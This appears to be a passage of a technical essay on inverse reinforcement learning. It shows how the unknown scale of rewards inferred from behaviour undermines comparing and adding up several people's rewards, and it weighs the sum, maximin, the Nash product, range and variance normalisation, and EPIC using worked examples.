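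All three rows lead to the same behaviour. The root mean square of the centred rewards is 2.02, so the last step divides both the rewards and the temperature by 2.02. A manager with ten times the costs and ten times the temperature would end up in the same row. The 0.49 therefore measures how noisy Zurcher's choices are relative to the size of his own reward. It also depends on how much weight each state gets in the average. If worn engines make up 90% of the average instead of half, his temperature becomes 0.93, although he behaves as before.

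TRAIL-IRL has a harder task than this, because it starts with a mixture of tracks and doesn't know which animals belong together. Zhu, Fang and Zheng prove that the distribution of tracks determines the number of rewards and temperatures, their values and how common each combination is, on these conditions:

- The analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and how likely a track is to start in each state.
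- Every state can be reached from every other.
- The rewards are weighted sums of known features and follow the two rules.
- The rewards all differ, the temperatures all differ, and every combination of the two occurs.
- Each track has at least 2KHn − 1 steps, where K is the number of rewards, H the number of temperatures and n the number of states.

The white stork tracks are much too short to meet the last condition. Zhu, Fang and Zheng divided the map into 7,893 squares, each 20 km wide, and recorded once a day from August to October whether a bird had stayed in its square or in which of eight directions it had moved. With four rewards and three temperatures, the theorem requires 189,431 steps, or more than 500 years of daily decisions. The tracks averaged 74 steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so tracks this short may still be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee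 it.

The number of groups was chosen using a standard score that penalises extra parameters. With four rewards, a single temperature scored 198 points worse than three temperatures, a large difference. Three rewards scored only 1.75 points worse than four, so the fourth is doubtful. The storks in the group that flew south-west had an average age of 0.17 years, while those in the group that mostly stayed north averaged 2.4. Rescaling the rewards wouldn't affect this finding, which is about where birds want to go, but the three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05) do depend on the rule about the size of the rewards.

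*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses the same remedy for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players choose noisily with the same temperature, and the payoffs are again a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. A least-squares fit to the observed play gives θ divided by the temperature. The paper separates the two by assuming a known length for θ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This uniquely determines the reward and temperature if the play contains enough information to tell the features apart and isn't uniformly random.

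If the assumed length is wrong, the temperature is wrong by the same factor:

estimated temperature = true temperature × (assumed length / true length).

In one test by Virk and colleagues, the true length was 5 and the true temperature 2, so an analyst who assumed a length of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4 but still get the relative weights of the features right. When they varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true length to ten times it, the error in the relative weights stayed small. They set the length to 1 "without loss of generality", which is true within one game but not when comparing the stakes of two games. A zero-sum game measures one player's gain and the other's loss in the same unit from the start.

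### Telling people what to want

A more direct approach is to give people a reward and see how well they pursue it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) begin with a calibration phase, which estimates β from choices made under a known reward. For example, if one of two options is worth 2 points more and a person picks it 88% of the time, their β is 1 per point. The program then uses this β to infer an unknown reward.

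Their tasks used grids of coloured squares, and the reward depended on the colours. They fitted β to five answers for each of four known rewards, then gave the program five answers about an unknown reward. They did this separately for demonstrations, for comparisons and for a third kind of feedback in which the person decides when to stop a robot. With very noisy simulated people, the fitted β led to much better plans than the usual assumption that β is 1, and the plans were about as good as those from the true β.

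Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose someone chooses the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 2. Under the true reward, the program gives this mistake a probability of 12% if β = 1 but only 0.005% if β = 5, so with the higher β a single mistake can make the program reject the true reward. But if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the program assumes.

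Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. For each reward, the program learned β from the other four. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls, and fitting β improved the results. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which were easy and which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

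This study is modest evidence that noise carries over from one reward to another when the grid and the controls stay the same. It also suggests that noise doesn't carry over between kinds of task, since the same seven people were careful in one and error-prone in the other. In simulations of people who cared too little about the future, the fitted β was similar for all rewards. When the simulated people instead overestimated the chance of good outcomes, β varied much more between rewards, and fitting it was no better than assuming it was 1. Ghosal and colleagues concede that their method requires them to "incept" a reward into someone's head, and that how to estimate β in practice is an open question.

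Even a perfect calibration measures noise relative to how much the person cares about points. Suppose the two commuters play such a game, and with 2 points at stake they choose the better option 88% and 98% of the time, just as they do with the roads. The calibration gives the second commuter twice the β of the first, so the program estimates that both gain the equivalent of 2 points from the quicker road. But the second commuter may be just as noisy as the first and care twice as much about points. In that case, the quicker road is also worth twice as much to the second commuter as to the first. Points would provide a common unit if a point mattered equally to everyone, but that is the kind of fact the calibration was supposed to supply.

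### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. If two commuters both choose the quicker road 88% of the time, but one decides at a glance and the other thinks it over, they may differ in a way their choices don't show.

Psychologists usually describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*. While someone decides, a running total of evidence moves up and down at random, with an average drift of v per second towards the better option. The person chooses when the total reaches b or −b. The drift is the difference in value between the options, and the threshold b reflects how careful the person is. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the probability of choosing the better option as

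P = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product bv. The average response time provides a second equation. The total is at b or −b when the person decides, so its average at that moment is b(2P − 1). This must equal the drift multiplied by the average time, which gives

average time = b(2P − 1)/v.

Since P is known, we can calculate b/v from the time, and then b and v from bv and b/v. The formulas assume that the random part of the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 over one second. This standard deviation is larger for the third person in the table.

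| Difference in value (v) | Threshold (b) | Noise | Chooses better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 3.05 s |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 88% | 3.05 s |

The first person is careful and has little at stake, and the second is hasty and has more at stake. They make the same choices, but their response times distinguish them. Response times can't distinguish the first person from the third, who makes the same choices in the same time with ten times as much at stake. Multiplying the drift, the threshold and the noise by ten makes the total move ten times as far at every step, but the thresholds are also ten times farther away, so the total reaches them at the same moment.

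*Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling* reports that psychologists typically deal with this by fixing the noise at 0.1 or 1, and that the exact value is arbitrary. The scale also depends on the unit of time. If an analyst measures in milliseconds instead of seconds and keeps the noise at 1, every difference in value becomes about 32 times smaller.

Recent work on preference learning follows the same convention. Echenique et al. and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) both set the noise to 1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also fixes the thresholds at ½ and −½. That makes β equal to 1, which is the usual assumption about temperature in a different form.

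Echenique and colleagues write that response times determine both the threshold and the scale of utility, which is true once the noise is set to 1. Because they want to estimate the average reward of many anonymous people who each answer one question, they also assume that everyone has the same threshold. They prove that if thresholds differ, their estimate of the threshold approaches the lowest one in the population. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each recognisable group, such as people who used the same interface.

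Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. With 5,000 answers, the inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of rewards fitted to each person separately, compared with about 0.994 for a method that used only choices. Both are close to 1, a perfect match. They used cosine similarity, which ignores length, because the threshold was unknown and they could compare only the reward's direction. The real data therefore don't test whether the method recovers the scale.

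Other uses of response times don't need the scale. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer used them to infer which option someone prefers when choices are noisy. *ResponseRank* treats fast answers as a sign of strong preferences, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that many old experiments recorded time stamps that researchers could use in this way.

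Response times let us compare two people's reward scales without assuming that they are equally careful, but we do have to assume that their evidence is equally noisy and that the same difference in value produces the same drift in both. A commuter who knows the roads well may decide quickly and correctly because the evidence is clear, and would look like someone who cares a lot. Such assumptions can reverse a conclusion. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* reanalysed an experiment with a related model of how people accumulate evidence. The relationship between one of the model's parameters and people's performance on another task was positive or negative depending on which parameter the analyst fixed to set the scale.

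### The cost of a wrong temperature

If none of this evidence is convincing, a program has to assume a temperature. When the program is learning about one person, a wrong temperature affects only the size of the learned rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that these rewards still rank all policies correctly under both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum-causal-entropy model.

The guarantee covers no other mistake in either model. If the program uses the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, the learned reward may not have the right optimal policies, however small the error. Skalse and Abate also show that scale and noise are linked in other models too. If small changes in the reward caused only small changes in behaviour, and rescaling the reward never changed behaviour, we could shrink any reward towards zero without affecting what the person does, so the person would behave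 as if the reward were zero. In any model where behaviour depends smoothly on the reward, the reward's scale must therefore affect behaviour, unless the reward has no effect at all.

Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a wrong β leads to worse plans is consistent with the guarantee, which assumes unlimited data and a program that can make the reward as large or small as needed. Their program had only five answers and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, which need not include a rescaled version of the true one.

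The size of the reward also matters for one person when the program adds it to another quantity. Suppose the program can ask Zurcher a question before it acts, and its designer has set the penalty for bothering him at 2. If his answer would raise his expected return by 5, the program should ask. If it assumes a temperature of 1 when his is 10, it values the improvement at 0.5 and doesn't ask.

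## Adding up several people's rewards

Suppose a household robot can do a job in two ways. Option X gives Ana a reward of −1 and Ben a reward of 0, and option Y gives Ana 0 and Ben −2. A program inferred these rewards from Ana's and Ben's behaviour, and the robot picks the option with the higher sum. The sum is −1 for X and −2 for Y, so the robot picks X.

If we multiply Ana's reward function by three, she loses 3 from X, and the robot picks Y. Ana's behaviour fits both scales equally well (if her choices are noisy, we also have to triple her temperature). But the robot's choice makes Ana worse off under the first scale and Ben worse off under the second.

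Multiplying both people's rewards by three would not have changed the robot's choice, since −3 is still better than −6. The choice depends on Ana's scale relative to Ben's, and it changes once that ratio is more than twice what the program assumed.

### What free scales leave undecided

With n people, the robot maximises

c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + … + c_nG_n,

where G_i is person i's expected return in whatever units the program happened to use, and c_i is the positive number that converts those units into a common one. Behaviour leaves every c_i free. It also leaves a constant free in each person's return, but this is harmless because it adds the same amount to every option.

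If X is better than Y for at least one person and worse for nobody, X has the higher sum whatever the weights. If some people prefer X and others prefer Y, a large enough weight on one person who prefers X gives X the higher sum, and the same is true for Y. So we can use the inferred rewards to choose between two options only when one of them is worse for nobody.

With more options, the weights can also decide how people share a loss. Let Z be a third option under which Ana loses 0.4 and Ben loses 0.8, and let Ana's true scale be c times the assumed one. The total loss is then c under X, 2 under Y and 0.4c + 0.8 under Z. X is best if c is below 4/3, Z is best if c is between 4/3 and 3, and Y is best if c is above 3. If Ana lost 0.6 and Ben lost 1.2 under Z instead, no value of c would make Z best, because tossing a coin between X and Y would reduce their average losses to 0.5 and 1. Leaving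 the weights free rules out an option only if another option, or a lottery over other options, is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) describes two ways to proceed when we want to maximise the sum but lack the information to compute it. The cautious way is to rank two options only when the answer is certain. Even rough knowledge of the scales can help. The economist Amartya Sen's example is that Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Sen proposed allowing a range of relative scales and ranking two options only if the same one has the higher sum throughout the range. For instance, if we are sure that Ana's scale is at most 1.5 times the assumed one, we can conclude that X is better than Y without knowing her exact scale.

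The bolder way is to estimate the scales and maximise the expected sum. But probabilities alone don't determine which option is best, because someone also has to decide whose unit to hold fixed. Suppose c is equally likely to be 1 or 4. In Ben's units, X loses 2.5 on average and Y loses 2, so Y looks better. In Ana's units, X loses 1, while Y loses 2 if c is 1 and 0.5 if c is 4, an average loss of 1.25, so X looks better.

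### What a rule has to compare

In 1970 Sen began to classify rules for combining people's welfare by which comparisons between people each rule requires, and Roberts and others later worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows. Some comparisons are of differences in welfare, such as "Ben loses more from Y than Ana loses from X", and others are of levels, such as "Ana is worse off under X than Ben is under Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* matches each kind of comparison with the changes to the welfare numbers that preserve it.

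| What we can compare between people | Changes that preserve this information | A rule that needs nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Follow one person's preferences |
| Differences | The same multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Highest sum |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Maximin |
| Differences and levels | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | Either of the last two |

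If we can compare people's gains and losses in reward, but not their reward levels, the only acceptable rules are weighted sums, and treating everyone alike makes the weights equal. If we can compare only levels, treating everyone alike and showing some concern for the worse off leads to *maximin*, the rule that picks the option in which the worst-off person does best.

Rewards inferred from one person's behaviour at a time belong in the first row, because each person's multiplier and constant are free. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a theorem for this case. It covers any consistent ranking of the options that depends only on how much each person gets from them. If such a ranking counts a gain for everybody as an improvement, doesn't jump when the numbers change slightly, and doesn't depend on each person's multiplier and constant, it must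 follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

The reason is that we can separately multiply each person's rewards by a positive number and add a constant, which can turn their rewards for two options into any other two numbers in the same order. Ben's 0 and −2 could just as well be 0 and −0.001, or 50 and 10. When we compare only two options, the ranking can therefore use only the order of each person's rewards. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that orders alone aren't enough for a fair rule. Rules that set each person's scale by the range or variance of their rewards avoid the theorem because they use rewards from more than the two options being compared.

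Knowing whose loss is larger would settle the choice for Ana and Ben, but Roberts shows that it isn't always enough for three people. Suppose X hurts Ana, while Y hurts Ben and a third person, Cem. Even if Ana's loss is the largest of the three, it may be smaller than Ben's and Cem's combined. If we can find another outcome that is worse for Ben than Y by exactly as much as Cem loses under Y, Ben's loss in that outcome equals his and Cem's combined loss under Y. We can then compare it with Ana's loss to learn whether X or Y has the higher total reward.

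In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) challenges the idea that a good rule must ignore such changes to the numbers. Tripling the number for Ana's loss could mean that the unit has changed or that she really loses three times as much. The standard framework treats both cases alike because it contains only the numbers and not what they represent. Nebel argues that a real change in someone's well-being may matter even though a change of unit doesn't. Someone who agrees can hold that either X or Y really is better for Ana and Ben together, and that their behaviour doesn't show which. Someone who thinks that comparisons between people are meaningless has to deny this. On either view, the program lacks the number it would need to weigh Ana's reward against Ben's.

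### Sum, maximin and the Nash product

A third well-known rule is the *Nash product*, which John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. It multiplies together people's gains over a reference point. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a return of 0 without the robot, and the robot's work is worth 4 to each of them before costs. Then X gives Ana 3 and Ben 4, and Y gives Ana 4 and Ben 2. The table shows which option each rule picks, with the totals, minimums or products for X and Y in brackets.

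| Change to the inferred rewards | Returns from X (Ana, Ben) | Returns from Y (Ana, Ben) | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | X (7, 6) | X (3, 2) | X (12, 8) |
| Triple Ana's | 9, 4 | 12, 2 | Y (13, 14) | X (4, 2) | X (36, 24) |
| Halve Ana's | 1.5, 4 | 2, 2 | X (5.5, 4) | Y (1.5, 2) | X (6, 4) |
| Add 3 to all of Ben's returns | 3, 7 | 4, 5 | X (10, 9) | Y (3, 4) | X (12, 8) |

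Ana and Ben behave the same way in all four rows. The sum is sensitive to Ana's scale but not to the constant, while maximin is sensitive to both. Ana's scale has opposite effects on the two rules. Maximin favors her when her positive returns are halved, because she then looks worse off, whereas the sum favors her when her rewards are large.

The Nash product picks X every time. Multiplying Ana's rewards multiplies the products for X and Y by the same number, and adding 3 to all of Ben's returns also raises his reference point by 3, so his gains stay the same. In effect, the rule compares proportions. X takes away a quarter of what Ana would gain from the robot and Y takes away half of what Ben would gain, and these fractions don't depend on anyone's units.

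They do depend on the reference points. Suppose that without the robot a neighbour would help Ana, which would be worth 2.5 to her. Her gain from the robot is then only 0.5 under X and 1.5 under Y, so the products are 2 and 3, and Y wins. We can learn from Ana's choices how much she values the neighbour's help compared with the robot's, but not whether that help is the right starting point for dividing burdens between her and Ben. In bargaining it makes sense for people with good alternatives to get more, because they can walk away, but it is less clear why a robot should put less of the burden on Ana because a neighbour would help her.

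The Nash product avoids Blackorby and Bossert's theorem because its reference point brings in people's returns from a third outcome. But the rule only works for options that leave nobody below their reference point, since two losses would multiply to a positive number. A cruder rule that also ignores scale is to minimise the number of people who fall below their reference points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a head-count rule and compares it to a simple measure of poverty.

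### Shaping and the starting state

If all the options start in the same state, shaping a person's reward changes their return from every option by the same amount, so the option with the highest sum stays the same. But shaping also changes the level of that person's returns, which matters for maximin. Shaping Ben's reward has the same kind of effect there as adding 3 to all his returns in the table.

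Comparisons between different states are less safe. Suppose a robot borrows one of Zurcher's buses and can return it with a good or a worn engine. Under his actual costs, a good engine has a value of −10 to him and a worn one has a value of −15, so the robot should return a good one. Shaping his reward with a potential of 0 for a good engine and −10 for a worn one changes these values to −10 and −5, so a robot trying to help Zurcher would return a worn engine. If Zurcher's choices are noisy, the logarithm of his policy is another reward that fits his behaviour. It gives both states a value of 0, so the robot would have no reason to prefer either engine.

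### Robots that consider bystanders

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, designed agents that add other people's values to their own objective. The agent does its task first, and other people then use the same environment. At each step the agent gets α₁ times its own reward. When it finishes, in state s′, it also gets

γα₂ × (the average value of s′ to the people who may come next).

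In one test, agents prepare food in a shared kitchen, and every action reduces the agent's reward by 1. With both coefficients set to 1, the agent takes an extra step to close the fridge so that the next cook's ingredients don't spoil. If the next cook has a peanut allergy, the agent takes two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients" and set them by hand. In another of their tests, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden, and the owner's reward drops by 20 whenever anyone walks through it. The agent can also build a fence to keep itself and a third person out, but this lowers its own reward by 50. The agent crosses the garden if the owner's coefficient is 0, walks around it if the coefficient is 1, and builds the fence if it is 10.

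The agent's behaviour depends only on the coefficient multiplied by the owner's reward, so a coefficient of 10 and a loss of 20 have the same effect as a coefficient of 1 and a loss of 200. If a program inferred the owner's reward using the wrong temperature, a coefficient of 1 could therefore lead to any of the three behaviours, apart from ties. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this.

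The researchers avoid this problem in their own experiments because they wrote everyone's rewards themselves. They found that raising the coefficient from 0 at first helped the next agent a lot and hurt the first only a little. Raising it further made the first agent carry materials for the next one, which lowered the average of their rewards. They conclude that too much caring is bad for the group. If the rewards were instead inferred from two people, whether the average rose or fell could depend on whose reward happened to be on the larger scale.

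Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, suggest that an agent could use inverse reinforcement learning to learn what others want. In their own method, the agent estimates another agent's value by imagining itself in the other's place. This measures both agents' values in the first agent's units, but only by assuming that the other agent wants at least some of the same things and wants them just as much.

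If inverse reinforcement learning supplied the values for Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method, shaping would be a problem as well as scale, because the agent compares different final states, like the two engines. An earlier paper, also called *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), describes a version for people who act at the same time as the agent. This version adds up everyone's rewards step by step. If the sum starts from one fixed state and runs to the end with a single discount factor, the shaping terms cancel as usual, but the coefficients are still arbitrary.

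Another version doesn't use other people's rewards. Instead, it rewards the agent for the share of other people who can still do their tasks. In a test with a mail room, the agent must choose where to leave the only key. When α₂ is 1, it chooses the nearest place, which two of the five other agents can reach. When α₂ is 5, it chooses a place that four can reach, and when α₂ is 25, it walks to one that all five can reach. This version counts every blocked task equally, even if one person is waiting for medicine and another for a catalogue.

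A designer can face the same problem with only one person's reward, as with the penalty for bothering Zurcher with a question. Several methods for avoiding side effects subtract a penalty from the task reward. The penalty is a weight multiplied by how much the agent has changed its surroundings. If the designer infers the task reward from a person's behaviour, they can't choose a sensible weight without knowing the reward's scale.

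### What altruistic choices reveal

So far, Ana's behaviour has contained no information about Ben's rewards. But people often give something up for others, and these choices show how they trade other people's rewards against their own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each person i in a group maximises

(i's own reward) + w_i × (the average of the others' own rewards).

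The altruism level w_i is 0 for a selfish person, 1 for someone who gives the others' average reward as much weight as their own, and negative for someone who wants to harm others.

Suppose Ana is indifferent between X, which lowers her reward by 1, and Y, which lowers Ben's by 2. Her altruism level is then 0.5, because 1 = 0.5 × 2. Suppose Ben is indifferent between losing 2 and letting Ana lose 4, so his level is also 0.5. If we triple Ana's rewards again, X lowers her reward by 3, and her indifference implies a level of 1.5. Her loss of 4 becomes 12, so Ben's level falls to 1/6. The same choices now make Ana look as if she cares more about Ben's rewards than her own, and make Ben look almost selfish. Only the product of the two levels, 0.25, is unchanged.

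Villin and Dimitrakakis nevertheless prove that people's behaviour in different groups can determine everyone's altruism level exactly, and their rewards up to a constant. Behaviour in a single group determines the rewards only up to shaping, even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is. Moving Ana to another group is like moving her to another environment, because her new companions act differently and so change what is likely to happen after each of her actions. For groups of n people, one extra person is enough to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice. The groups must also differ enough in how their members behave.

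The theorem assumes that the observer knows the temperature and that it is the same for everyone. The proof in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a longer version of the paper, shows where this matters. A proportional change in Ben's rewards could otherwise hide a change in Ana's altruism level. But with a fixed temperature, larger rewards would make Ben choose more consistently, and the observer would see this. Choice noise therefore serves as a common unit between people. If Ana and Ben can have different temperatures, the calculation with 1.5 and 1/6 is possible again.

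With three or more people, the model has another source of information because it assumes that Ana cares equally about everyone. If she gives up more for Ben than for Cem when the program has assigned them equal losses, the model implies that Ben's loss is actually larger than Cem's, but Ana may just like Ben more.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on simulated agents. They did not give the methods the temperature, but all rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the methods used these limits. In random games with three players and 512 states, the best method's error for altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one, where 1 is as bad as guessing. The researchers then simulated three chefs who worked in pairs and were selfish or slightly hostile to each other, and replaced one chef with an AI whose altruism level they could set. When the AI had learned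 from all three pairs, its partner did almost as well as with an AI given the true rewards. When the AI used a competing method that learned from only one pair, raising its altruism level didn't help its partner and sometimes made things worse.

The researchers chose the AI's level themselves, trying values from −8 to 8. The chefs' behaviour showed how each chef weighed the other's rewards, but a program that serves both needs its own rate. Ana's and Ben's choices don't provide one either. By Ana's rate, X and Y are equally bad. By Ben's rate, his loss of 2 matters as much as a loss of 4 to Ana, so X is clearly better. Each gives their own loss extra weight, and the observer can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from Ana and how much from Ben. If they were equally altruistic, X would be better, but nothing in their choices shows that they are.

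Ana's rate also depends on how much she thinks Ben minds. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that people know each other's rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. Ana may well know what Ben likes and dislikes, but to compare the size of his losses with hers, she would have to solve the same problem as the robot.

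## Setting each person's scale by range or variance

If neither Ana's nor Ben's exchange rate is acceptable, a program can calculate each person's scale from their own rewards. The best-known method is the *zero–one rule*, which gives each person's best outcome a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0. The *variance rule* rescales each person's rewards so that everyone's rewards have the same variance. A third rule sets the gap between each person's best outcome and their average outcome to 1.

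All three rules cancel the multiplier that behaviour doesn't determine. Tripling Ana's rewards also triples their range, their standard deviation and the gap between best and average, so dividing by any of these gives the same numbers as before. A wrong guess about her temperature cancels too, because it only rescales the learned reward.

### Three rules and four plans

Suppose the household robot has time for one of four plans this evening. Ana cares only whether it does the laundry, and Ben's favourite by far is a roast dinner. The table shows their inferred rewards in arbitrary units, then each plan's total after rescaling by each rule.

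| Plan | Ana | Ben | Zero–one | Variance | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry and dishes | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| Laundry and windows | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shopping | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Roast dinner | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 1.54 |

The zero–one rule picks laundry and dishes, and the variance rule picks the roast dinner. Both people's rewards have a range of 10, so the zero–one rule treats their units as equal. But Ana's standard deviation is 5 and Ben's is only 3.9, because three of his four rewards are close together. The variance rule therefore counts one unit of Ben's reward as 1.28 units of Ana's, so the 9 units he gains from the roast outweigh the 10 she loses.

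Best minus average agrees with the zero–one rule here. Stuart Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, finds it the most appealing of the three because the average is what someone can expect if the agent acts at random, and the agent's job is to get from there to the best. However, turning a person's rewards upside down can change their scale under this rule. If Ben has one terrible outcome instead of one wonderful one, his best minus his average falls from 6.5 to 3.5, and each unit of his reward counts almost twice as much. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject the rule for this reason.

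They also reject the zero–one rule, using the example of one person, Sophie, who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories against each other. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The zero–one rule makes a lie as bad under the second theory as the worst possible world is under the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001%. The rule gives far too much influence to a theory that sorts everything into two classes, as Ana's rewards do. The variance rule gives such rewards less weight, though it doesn't remove the problem entirely.

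### Relative utilitarianism

Economists use the term *relative utilitarianism* for applying the zero–one rule and then adding up the results. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that, for preferences over lotteries, it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The main condition they relaxed requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. That condition rules out using the strength of preferences, which can show only through comparisons with other options.

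Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a shorter argument, which starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society prefers any change that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

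To fix the weights, Karni and Weymark add a condition of impartiality. If two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by probabilities. Ben finds shopping as good as a 30% chance of the roast, with his worst plan otherwise. He finds doing the laundry and dishes as good as a 10% chance of the roast, again with his worst plan otherwise. His preference for shopping over laundry and dishes therefore has a strength of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If Ana has the opposite preference with the same strength, society can be indifferent only if 0.2 times her weight equals 0.2 times his, so their weights must be equal.

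The proof is short because the measure of strength already uses the zero–one scale. Someone who doubts that Ana's 0.2 is as large as Ben's 0.2 has no reason to accept the condition. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a normative judgement, and that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

### When the numbers are learned rewards

The rewards in the table were for whole outcomes, but inverse reinforcement learning produces rewards for single steps. Taking the range or variance of these step rewards is a mistake, because potential-based shaping changes both. Here are Zurcher's monthly rewards again, next to the version shaped with a potential of 0 for a good engine and 10 for a worn one.

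| Month | Actual costs | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a good engine, which stays good | −1 | −1 |
| Keeps a good engine, which wears out | −1 | 7 |
| Replaces a good engine | −7 | −7 |
| Keeps a worn engine | −4 | −6 |
| Replaces a worn engine | −7 | −17 |
| **Range** | 6 | 24 |
| **Standard deviation** | 2.7 | 7.9 |

Suppose the manager of a neighbouring garage has the same costs as Zurcher and makes the same decisions. A program happens to learn the actual costs for the neighbour and the shaped version for Zurcher. Both men have a worn engine, and a robot mechanic must make either Zurcher wait three months or the neighbour wait one. Waiting three months lowers Zurcher's return by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, and waiting one month lowers the neighbour's by 1. Since the two men are alike, the neighbour should wait.

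If the program divides by the range of the monthly rewards, Zurcher's loss becomes 2.44/24 = 0.10 and the neighbour's becomes 1/6 = 0.17, so the robot keeps Zurcher waiting. Dividing by the standard deviation leads to the same mistake, with losses of 0.31 and 0.37. Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, and the program has no evidence favouring either.

The remedy is to normalise expected returns instead of monthly rewards. Starting from a state that everyone shares, the program finds each person's best and worst policies and computes

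normalised return = (G − G_worst)/(G_best − G_worst).

Shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy from that state, so it cancels in both differences. With a worn engine, Zurcher's best policy returns −15 and his worst, replacing the engine every month, returns −35. Shaping changes these returns to −25 and −45, but the gap is still 20. The losses become 0.12 and 0.05, and the neighbour waits. The gap also stays the same if Zurcher pays 4 in the months when an engine wears out instead of 1 every month, because expected returns depend only on averages. The variance of returns across policies has the same advantages. Armstrong defines all his rules on the expected utilities of policies.

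The gap between the best and worst policies still depends on the start state. If Zurcher starts with a good engine, his best policy is worth −10 and his worst is still worth −35, so the gap is 25. Everyone's scale therefore has to be set using the same start state or the same mixture of start states.

The gap can also be very hard to estimate, because it depends on a policy that nobody would follow. Suppose a program estimates the loss from replacing a good engine as 10 when it is actually 5. The return of the worst policy then falls to −55, the gap doubles to 40, and Zurcher's losses count half as much. The program may not be able to correct the error from his choices, because he would rarely replace a good engine whether the loss was 5 or 10. The gap is even harder to estimate for an observer who knows only his optimal policy, since that policy puts no limit on how bad his worst one is.

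### A canonical form for rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping in another way. Their method, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts a reward to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are random draws from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving a state, it also lowers the average reward for leaving that state by the same amount, and subtracting this average cancels the change. The term with s′ does the same for the state the step leads to, and the last term removes any constant. With equal probabilities for states and actions, the five kinds of month in Zurcher's table get canonical rewards of 3.6, 2.4, −2.4, 0.9 and −0.9, whether we start from his actual costs or from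 the shaped version.

EPIC's second stage compares two canonical rewards by their correlation ρ, using the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when one reward is a positive multiple of the other, possibly plus a constant, and 1 when the multiple is negative. Gleave and colleagues built EPIC to check learned rewards against a known one. The usual test was to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behavior, but this can miss errors that appear only when the environment changes.

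For that purpose, ignoring scale is an advantage. EPIC can show that Ana and Ben want the same things, but not who wants them more, because EPIC assigns distance 0 to a reward and ten times that reward.

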